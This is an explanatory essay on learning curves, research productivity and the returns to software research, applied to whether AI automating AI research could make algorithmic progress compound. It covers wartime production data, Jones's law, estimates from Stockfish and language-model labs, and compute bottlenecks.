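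Past production was harder to establish. A company that had built 1,000 trucks before the war gained less experience from its next 1,000 than a company starting from nothing. For the second and third datasets, Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier output by category. American factories had built roughly 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that every aircraft model began with experience equal to 20 percent of its wartime production. For example, the United States built 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters, so that model started with an assumed experience of 136 aircraft.

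The main regression relates the monthly change in log cost to the change in log experience, the change in log output, and a constant that serves as the time trend. It pools all products in a dataset and assumes they share the same coefficients. Output had little effect in any of the datasets, so economies of scale do not seem to explain the results.

| Data | Monthly fall in cost | Exponent without time trend | Exponent with time trend | Share of fall due to time |
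|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

For labour hours, the time trend was 2.2 percent a month, a third of the total fall, and experience accounted for the rest. In the other two datasets, experience accounted for a little under half of the fall. Lafond and colleagues describe this as roughly equal contributions from experience and time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022), the journal version, keeps that conclusion. Leaving out the time trend raised the exponent by almost 80 percent for both unit costs and contract prices, which is the kind of bias Nordhaus had warned about.

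The evidence is strongest for labour hours, where the effects of experience and time are both large compared with their standard errors. It is weakest for contract prices, where neither effect is statistically significant once the regression includes both, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The government also often used Wright's law when it negotiated with aircraft makers, so some contract prices may follow an experience curve because the negotiators assumed one.

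The war also did not fully separate experience from time. The correlation between the two was 0.81 for labour hours, 0.59 for unit costs and 0.86 for contract prices. These correlations are lower than in ordinary industrial data, where they are often above 0.9, but high enough to leave considerable uncertainty. Changing the assumptions about pre-war output changes the result, often by raising the share attributed to time. Lafond and colleagues estimate that that share could not exceed about 70 percent under any plausible assumption.

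Each effect combines several causes. The outside trend lowered costs by 2.2 percent a month, or more than 20 percent a year, about twice as fast as solar modules have become cheaper since 1980. It probably includes war-specific changes that helped many factories at once, such as federal research and new machinery. The experience term includes anything that grew with a product's own output. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for individual products, so they could not separate research from learning on the factory floor. They conclude that a large increase in demand would probably have lowered costs, but they do not say how.

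The result also comes mainly from factories building products to fixed designs. Boeing settled the basic design of the B-17 after building 134 of the 6,981 it eventually made. AI researchers change the design with every generation of models, so the wartime shares are weak evidence of how much AI research benefits from its own past effort.

### The Liberty ships

External demand removes reverse causation, but an experience curve can still reflect another input that grew at the same time. American shipyards built more than 2,400 Liberty ships, a standard wartime cargo vessel, between December 1941 and the end of 1944. The labour needed for each ship fell so quickly that the case became a famous example of learning by doing. In 1965, the economist Leonard Rapping attributed much of the fall to what workers and organisations learned from building earlier ships.

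Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to assemble new data on the yards' investment in equipment. The yards had been adding machinery while they gained experience. A worker with a better crane or welding machine needs fewer hours to build a ship, even if nobody has learned anything. Including these data considerably changed the estimated effect of learning. Lafond and colleagues describe the result as showing that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the improvement came from the additional capital.

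Omitting machinery biases the learning exponent in the same way as omitting the time trend. Suppose machinery per worker grows by 20 percent a month, experience grows by 25 percent, and each 1 percent more machinery cuts labour hours by 0.4 percent. An analyst who ignores machinery will add 0.4 × 20/25, or 0.32, to the learning exponent. Even if there were no learning, the estimated exponent would be close to Wright's original figure of one third.

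Thompson also found records showing that part of the yards' gain came from building worse ships. Hours per ship can be compared fairly only if the ships are equally good. Likewise, the compute needed to reach a given AI capability can fall either because researchers found a better method or because a model does well on the chosen test but worse on other tasks.

The wartime labour-hours data have the weakness Thompson identified, because Lafond and colleagues had no records of machinery for each plant. Their model assumes that labour and capital needs change in step. If factories replaced workers with machines, labour hours would have fallen faster than total cost. This may be one reason labour hours fell so much faster than unit costs. The unit-cost data avoid this problem because they include the cost of capital. Experience accounts for 40 percent of the decline in unit costs, compared with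 67 percent of the decline in labour hours.

A time trend can also include the effect of capital. In a study of new factories, Bahk and Gort included a measure of how modern the equipment was, and the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed. The apparent outside progress had come from better machines. A time trend can likewise include the effect of an AI lab's chips, because the lab's stock of chips grows with both experience and calendar time.

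One approach is to study a workplace whose equipment stays the same. Levitt, List and Syverson followed a car assembly plant through its first year after a major redesign, during which its production technology barely changed. What's New Under the Sun reports that defects fell quickly at first and then more slowly, in a straight line on logarithmic axes. The improvements had visible causes. For example, when two parts kept fitting badly, workers traced the fault to a moulded component and fixed it by changing the plastic. Partway through the year, the plant added a second shift. After a week of training, the new shift's defect rate on its first full day matched that of the experienced shift, so most of the learning was in the plant's procedures rather than in individual workers' skills.

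## How fast does research get harder, and how does that relate to experience curves?

Repeating the same factory job makes it easier, but research tends to get harder as it advances. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much harder research has become in chips, farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

### Research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's yearly percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers improve a technology by 10 percent a year, and a decade later it takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. Most of their data record spending instead of head counts, so they divide spending by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of "effective" researchers the budget could have hired.

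Transistor counts kept pace with Moore's prediction between 1971 and 2014, growing by about 35 percent a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, but it remained steady.

Crops show a similar pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at about 1.5 percent a year, while research on better seeds grew much faster. The 2017 working-paper version of the study gives these figures:

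| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | Rose 23-fold | Fell 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Rose 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Rose 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | Rose 5-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | Rose 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
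| New drugs | 1970–2015 | Rose 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| Breast cancer, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | Rose 16-fold | Fell 23-fold |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | Rose 24-fold | Fell 25-fold |

For the diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved and effort in published research, because spending is hard to break down by disease. In the mid-1980s, each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But cancer research had become more productive in the decade before that decline, so research in some fields may get easier before it gets harder.

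Research could get harder in every existing field while new fields keep opening up. Figures for the whole economy include the effect of new fields, and they still show one of the largest declines in research productivity. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace.

### Disputes over output and effort

The size of the decline depends on what counts as output. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. Measured by the number of transistors added each year, output rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and output per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues accept that their definition is a convenience, and suggest that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting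 harder to achieve?" For AI research, percentage growth is the relevant measure, because returns compound only if the percentage growth rate rises.

Effort is also hard to define. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of chip research fell between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which companies' spending they included. When only Intel's spending is counted, the fall is 347-fold. The blog Nintil therefore asks whether ideas really became harder to find or some companies became worse at finding them. Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its expansion greatly exaggerates the growth of the whole industry's effort. The main estimate includes 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, so one company's performance affects it much less, but it would not reveal a decline in competence across the industry.

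Chipmakers also benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, which make their research look more productive than it is. These benefits could explain a measured decline in productivity only if they were larger in the early years, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that they were. Some of the added researchers probably duplicated each other's work, but productivity still declines even if the growth of effort is halved to allow for this.

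College graduates may also have become a less select group. If so, their average earnings understate how fast the price of a given level of talent rose. The article's online appendix (2019) corrects for this by assuming that the price rose one percentage point a year faster. Research productivity then falls by 4.1 percent a year in the whole economy and 5.8 percent in chips, instead of about 5 and 6.8 percent.

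None of these replies shows that the measured effort caused the measured progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested this in *Estimating Idea Production* with the same data for the American economy, and could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Effort and productivity had a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data were only about as informative as three for separating their effects. Erdil and colleagues conclude that crediting growth in the number of researchers with raising American productivity requires independent reasons.

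### Jones's law of motion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed an equation for how research produces growth. For algorithmic efficiency *A* and research effort *R*, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

*g*(*A*) = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

The exponent *λ* describes how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling effort raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, because people duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent *β* describes how much harder research gets as it advances. If *β* is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate from a given research effort.

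To solve the equation, multiply both sides by *A*^(*β*−1). The left side becomes the rate of change of *A*^*β*/*β*, and the right side becomes *R*^*λ*. Adding up both sides from time 0 to time *t* gives

*A*(*t*)^*β* = *A*(0)^*β* + *β* × *E*(*t*),

where *E*(*t*) is the accumulated total of *R*^*λ*. Once this total is large compared with the starting term, *A* is proportional to *E*^(1/*β*). The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls as *E*^(−1/*β*). This is Wright's law, with accumulated research in place of accumulated output and a learning exponent of 1/*β*. The starting term plays the same role as the aircraft that factories had built before the war.

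Accumulating *R*^*λ* instead of *R* also corrects the fault in a running total of person-years. If *λ* is 0.5, a thousand people working for one year add about 32 units of experience, while a hundred people working for ten years add 100, though both groups work 1,000 person-years.

If research effort stays constant, *E* grows by the same amount every year and progress slows in percentage terms. With *β* at 1 and little prior experience, efficiency grows in proportion to time. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes two years and the one after that takes four.

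### The returns to research

Suppose instead that research effort grows at a steady rate *g*(*R*). For efficiency to grow steadily too, the growth of *R*^*λ* must exactly offset the growing difficulty of research:

*λ* × *g*(*R*) = *β* × *g*(*A*).

Rearranging gives

*r* = *λ*/*β* = *g*(*A*)/*g*(*R*).

The ratio *r* measures the returns to research. If a lab permanently doubles its research effort, efficiency at first grows 2^*λ* times as fast. The extra progress then makes further research harder, so the growth rate gradually falls back to its old level. In the long run, efficiency is 2^*r* times as high as it would otherwise have been.

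The formula explains why, in Bloom and colleagues' data, research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips improved far faster. Chip research effort grew by only about 7 percent a year, while transistor counts grew by 35 percent. Assuming *λ* is 1, this gives *β* = 0.2 and *r* = 5. For the whole economy, the published estimate of *β* is about 3.1, so *r* is about 0.32. Each percentage gain in chips makes further research only slightly harder, but the industry made so many gains that the difficulty accumulated quickly.

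When growth is steady, *r* is also the slope of an experience curve plotted against a simple running total of research effort, so estimates of *r* have the time-trend bias described in the previous section. If outside discoveries add *h* to the growth rate of efficiency, dividing *g*(*A*) by *g*(*R*) gives *r* + *h*/*g*(*R*) instead of *r*.

If a lab's research effort doubles every year while its algorithmic efficiency triples, its apparent return is log 3 / log 2, or 1.58. But if published work by other researchers would have doubled the lab's efficiency every year anyway, the lab's own research contributed only a further factor of 1.5 a year. Its true return is then log 1.5 / log 2, or 0.58, which is exactly 1 lower than the apparent return.

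This calculation assumes that outside discoveries add to the lab's own without making its research harder. If everyone is searching for the same easy improvements, each outside discovery also leaves the lab with less to find. The bias is then smaller, and under steady growth it can disappear.

### When research effort grows with efficiency

So far, research effort has grown for reasons outside the equation, such as hiring. Now suppose that AI does research, so that better algorithms increase research effort. Let every 1 percent rise in efficiency raise research effort by *f* percent, which means *R* = *k* × *A*^*f* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into Jones's law gives

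*g*(*A*) = *k*^*λ* × *A*^(*λf* − *β*).

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if the exponent *λf* − *β* is positive, or equivalently if *r* × *f* > 1. If the exponent is zero, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate. If it is negative, growth slows down. For instance, if *r* is 0.8, growth speeds up only if *f* is greater than 1.25.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study by Erdil and colleagues, considers the case in which *f* is 1. In this case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and efficiency, *A*, is how much research a given amount of computation can do. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to *A*. Growth then accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and slows if it is less.

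The two versions of the fully automated lab used earlier to test Good's argument fall on opposite sides of this line. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the research needed for the next by 2^*β*, which was 3 in the first version and 1.5 in the second. With *λ* at 1, *r* is therefore 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second.

The dividing line depends on how strong the feedback is. Erdil and colleagues model an economy where better technology raises output, output pays for more capital, and capital does the research. If 1 percent more capital raises output by *α* percent, growth explodes when *r* + *α* exceeds 1. With *α* at 0.4, *r* only has to exceed 0.6. If research also requires experiments on a fixed stock of chips, *f* is below 1 and the required *r* is higher.

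### Estimates for software

The best data on software research come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers publish rating estimates for new versions and the number of tests they run on proposed changes. Erdil and colleagues converted the ratings into efficiency, counting about 99 extra rating points as halving the computation needed for the same strength of play. They had 255 efficiency measurements and measured research effort by the daily number of tests.

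They fitted a version of Jones's law that allows for random shocks and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a small neural network. The estimates were *λ* = 0.39, *β* = 0.48 and *r* = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for *r*, which is just below 1 but not statistically distinguishable from it. Testing appeared to affect progress (p = 0.004), although the developers may have run more tests when they had promising ideas.

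With *r* this close to 1, progress would slow gradually. The Stockfish exponents imply that, if research effort were proportional to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would reduce the growth rate by about 6 percent. After ten doublings, a program would be about a thousand times as efficient and still improving at 56 percent of its original rate. Software progress could therefore be very large without compounding, especially if full automation had first greatly increased research effort.

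Dividing the growth rates would have given a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, which implies an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The reason is that the shortcut is exact only under steady growth. In Jones's law, the growth rate of efficiency itself changes at the rate

*λ* × *g*(*R*) − *β* × *g*(*A*).

For Stockfish's average growth rates and fitted exponents, this comes to about −17 percent a year, which means efficiency was growing much faster than the increase in testing could sustain.

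For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers and used Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their initial 90 percent range for *r* was wide, from about 0.03 to 37.5.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median *r* | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
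| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but each is estimated from a single rate of progress. The data cannot show whether Jones's law describes the field, and the intervals leave out that uncertainty. Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and its data are especially rough. For that estimate, Erdil and colleagues combined a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

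The estimates also measure different types of efficiency. The computer vision figure measures the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure measures the amount of experience a system needs to learn a task. The dividing line of *r* = 1 applies to the compute needed to run an AI researcher, which neither figure measures. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate and concludes that the data are consistent with software alone producing accelerating growth, but don't strongly support it.

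Erdil and colleagues estimate that *r* is only about 0.25 for the American economy, so software research appears to get harder much more slowly than research in general.

### Language models

In 2025, Epoch AI's Ho and Whitfill extended the estimates to language models, again using papers to measure effort. The central estimate was above 1 and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the error bands were wide and overlapped. Papers are a poor measure of the effort behind language models, since much of the work is training trial models. The count for language research also leaves out contributions from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision.

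Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted compute at two thirds, based on its estimated share of research spending, and assumed that algorithmic efficiency tripled every year. These figures give an *r* of about 0.96. They also calculate that if compute for experiments stopped growing, the effective return would be a third as large, which would put all their estimates below 1.

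This second estimate leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill suggest that the omission makes *r* too low, whereas the time-trend formula implies that outside progress makes it too high. Both can be true because they refer to different returns. Suppose research effort grows by 50 percent a year inside the labs and by 10 percent in academia, and the two have equal weight. Combined effort then grows by 30 percent a year. If the return to combined effort is 1.5, efficiency grows by 45 percent a year. An analyst who counts only the labs' effort would estimate *r* as 45/50, or 0.9. That is too low if AI expands all research, since the return is then 1.5, but too high if AI expands only the labs' share, since the return is then 0.75.

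Forethought compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in human researchers and concluded that *r* was probably above 1. Its efficiency estimate combined two measures. The training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of given ability had halved about every four months, although cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explained part of that fall. Forethought settled on an efficiency doubling time of six months for both training and running models. The choice matters because, for the same growth in research effort, a four-month doubling time implies an *r* twice as high as an eight-month one.

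Ho and Whitfill also question whether Jones's law applies when research effort grows very quickly. Jones developed it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas a fully automated lab might increase its research effort many times over within months. The law places no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The calculation also treats better AI as more researchers, when it may mean more intelligent ones, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is worth.

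### What later work changed

By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues could compare several newer estimates of algorithmic progress. Their own calculation used the estimate that pretraining efficiency triples every year. They assumed that research effort also triples, based on the growth of staff and chips, and so put *r* at about 1. The table shows how *r* would change under other estimates of progress, with the same growth in effort.

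| Measure of algorithmic progress | Yearly growth | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, the estimate they used | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

The choice of output measure alone can therefore move *r* from well below 1 to well above it. The figures for small and frontier models come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales. So an estimate of *r* based on frontier models could be too high for a lab that has stopped adding chips.

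Research effort has also become harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their calculation because they didn't know how much of total research spending internal AI coding represented. They note that the growth implies effort rose much faster than the tripling they assumed.

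Such rapid change also makes the shortcut of dividing growth rates less reliable. The shortcut overestimated *r* for Stockfish, where growth was slowing. If AI research effort is growing so fast that algorithmic progress is speeding up, the same equation implies that the shortcut underestimates *r*. An analyst would then have to estimate *λ* and *β* from a detailed record of effort and efficiency, as Erdil and colleagues did for chess.

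## How strong must the feedback from AI to AI research be?

When AI does research, returns compound if *r* × *f* exceeds 1, where *f* is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues split *f* into two steps and write the condition for compounding as

returns to research × research response × capability response > 1.

As before, *r* is the returns to research. The research response is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1 percent. The capability response is the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1 percent and training compute stays fixed.

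The loop gain is the product of the three. If it is 0.5, a 1 percent gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent and so on, so the total never passes 2 percent. If it is 1.2, each round adds more than the one before.

### Estimating the three factors

The ratio of growth rates from the previous section implies that the returns to research are about 1. For the capability response, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many standard tests (benchmarks). Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, and this increase is fairly steady over a wide range of compute. If doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute, it also adds about 4.5 points.

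Elasticities compare percentage changes, but ECI is measured in points, so Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e*^ECI. The capability response is then 6.5, the number of ECI points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The research response is the percentage rise in research effort per ECI point. The choice of scale doesn't affect the loop gain. If Epoch AI doubled every model's score, the capability response would double and the research response would halve.

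The research response is the hardest of the three to measure. A lab could give some of its researchers a better model and compare their progress with their colleagues'. Surveys and trials of uplift come close, but they mostly measure how much faster people do their own tasks, which are only part of research.

A lab's budget gives an indirect estimate of how much AI labour contributes to research. A lab that spends its money well buys each input until another dollar would gain just as much if spent on a different one. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 percent. If running AI researchers takes up 20 percent of the research budget, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.2 percent. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives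 the same rule for machines in any field of research. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, making machines 1 percent more productive can initially speed up progress by at most 1 percent.

A more capable model does the work of more AI researchers. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one ECI point is worth the same as 16 to 35 percent more compute for running the model. If running the model takes up 20 percent of the research budget, one point would raise research effort by 3 to 6 percent. But labs don't publish that share, and the estimate of a point's value combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

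### A first calibration

With returns to research of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the research response must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent, continuously compounded, or about 17 percent with ordinary compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive on the continuously compounded measure. Under the budget method, a point could raise research effort that much only if labs spent at least half of their research money on running AI researchers.

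To estimate how much each point has added to uplift in practice, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and is 16 points away. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown any uplift. In the report that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from using Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold increase over 16 points gives ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point. The loop gain is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, so the feedback would have to be 1.8 times as strong for returns to compound.

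This figure is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overstated their uplift. The uplift also applies only to human work, and research also needs experiments. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If human work has that weight in research effort, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the loop gain falls to 0.19. With a twofold uplift, it falls to 0.09. The feedback would then have to be 5 to 11 times as strong. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) gives almost the same range, 5 to 10 times, and cites the same model.

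However, an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise, and compounding depends on how much the next point adds. Suppose the first eight points raised the uplift only to 1.2 and the next eight raised it to 4. Each of the later points would then have added about 15 percent, very close to the required rate. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the research response has been increasing. Their calculation also combines one model's score with a survey about a different model, and this mismatch matters because a few points can change the result.

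Two of the economists behind the model, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They consider the link from capability to research the most uncertain part, and they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Changing the growth rates

The result is also sensitive to the returns to research. The calibration assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but in the fastest estimate in the previous section, efficiency grows tenfold. The table applies the formula to other growth rates. These variants are not in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The last column assumes that each ECI point raises research effort by 9 percent.

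| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Returns to research | Required gain per ECI point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.48 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |

If efficiency grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the required gain falls to about 7 percent per point. The 9 percent estimate exceeds that, so the conclusion reverses. But if human work makes up only a third of research effort, the loop gain is about 0.4 even with tenfold growth. The case for compounding at present therefore depends on both the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress and a generous reading of the uplift survey.

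Faster growth in research effort raises the requirement again, because the same progress then took more work. This effect could be large, since OpenAI's internal AI coding grew 100-fold within six months. If such coding made up a tenth of research spending and kept growing at that pace, while the other inputs tripled yearly, research effort would grow almost sevenfold a year. The required gain per point would then be 27 percent if efficiency tripled and 13 percent if it grew tenfold. These figures are rough because the ratio assumes steady growth, which such a surge would break.

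### When experiments limit research

Even a loop gain above 1 may not last, because the elasticities can fall as AI improves. Jones shows that they can fall quickly when some tasks hold up the rest. In one example, machines account for a third of research spending, and progress depends on the harmonic mean of the output at each task, which gives most weight to the slowest tasks. Making the machines infinitely good at what they already do speeds up progress only 2.25-fold. If they also take over a quarter of the human tasks, the limit rises to 4-fold, and if they take over 90 percent, it rises to 225-fold. The research response therefore depends heavily on how many kinds of work AI can do.

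AI research also needs chips for experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab with a fixed number of chips can keep raising its research output by adding AI researchers. If it is below 1, they are complements, and output approaches a ceiling as the lab adds researchers.

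Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to a lab that has automated its research. If compute and labour are substitutes, *r* still only has to exceed 1 for growth to explode. If they are complements, growth explodes only if research gets easier as it advances, which is implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

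Inputs are often complements in other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At 0.7, with spending split equally between labour and compute, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise research effort only about fivefold. That would still be a very large speed-up, but it would happen only once.

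Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour directly for AI labs. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years, and they measured how far the labs shifted towards compute in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

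They then counted experiments instead of raw computation. Frontier models had grown so fast that a near-full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

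The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version that counts experiments, this assumption makes the number of experiments constant, so the data contain no real variation in one of the two inputs. The other version is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different calculation lowered its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line. An experiment inside a lab would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the staff and compute that teams receive, or at least asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each.

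### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips by running small experiments and extrapolating from them. This works only if improvements that help a small model also help a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important improvements have depended on scale.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by changing components of small models and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate savings are multiplied. Including published estimates for changes they did not test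 still left the total reduction below a factor of 100.

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grows to 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, adds a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could account for.

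The largest transformer tested had only 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend would grow considerably when extrapolated to a 2023 model. The study also included no experiments on training data. Still, the gap between the two designs widened within the tested range, so it is wrong to treat efficiency as a single number that applies at every scale.

This weakens the calibration in two places. The capability response of 6.5 comes from changes in training compute, and it applies to algorithms only if better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. The estimate of returns to research comes from years when compute was growing, so it may include gains that a lab with fixed chips could not have made. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, which is their figure for small models, and research effort still tripled each year, the required gain per ECI point would be 42 percent.

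Measured efficiency can grow even when nobody discovers anything. Suppose a lab trains the same improved transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, while its efficiency relative to a plain transformer stays constant. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the baseline would see rapid algorithmic progress, even though all of the measured gain comes from the added compute.

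However, past experience may make the problem look worse than it is. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they mainly had reason to look for methods that work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do, but nobody knows how many such methods there are.

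### Growth spurts

A loop gain above 1 can also fall because AI improves only some parts of training. For example, training might have two steps that use equal compute, and AI might be able to improve only one of them.

The benefit of improving a step by another 1 percent is proportional to the step's share of the total cost, so the loop gain shrinks as the step gets cheaper. If the loop gain would be 3 for an improvement in the whole process, it is 1.5 while the step accounts for half the cost. Once the step is twice as efficient, it accounts for a third of the cost, and the loop gain falls to 1. Growth therefore looks like compounding at first but then fades, unless AI learns to improve the other step as well.

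Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

That result also matters for a feedback loop that the calibration omits. Software that runs models with less compute lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, even if the models are no better. This loop adds to the main one, so returns could compound even if the main loop's gain stayed below 1. But if additional agents soon stop finding improvements, running more of them adds little.

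### Buying more chips

The limits on experiments and training scale matter less if the lab can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback in one model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so neither has to be strong enough alone.

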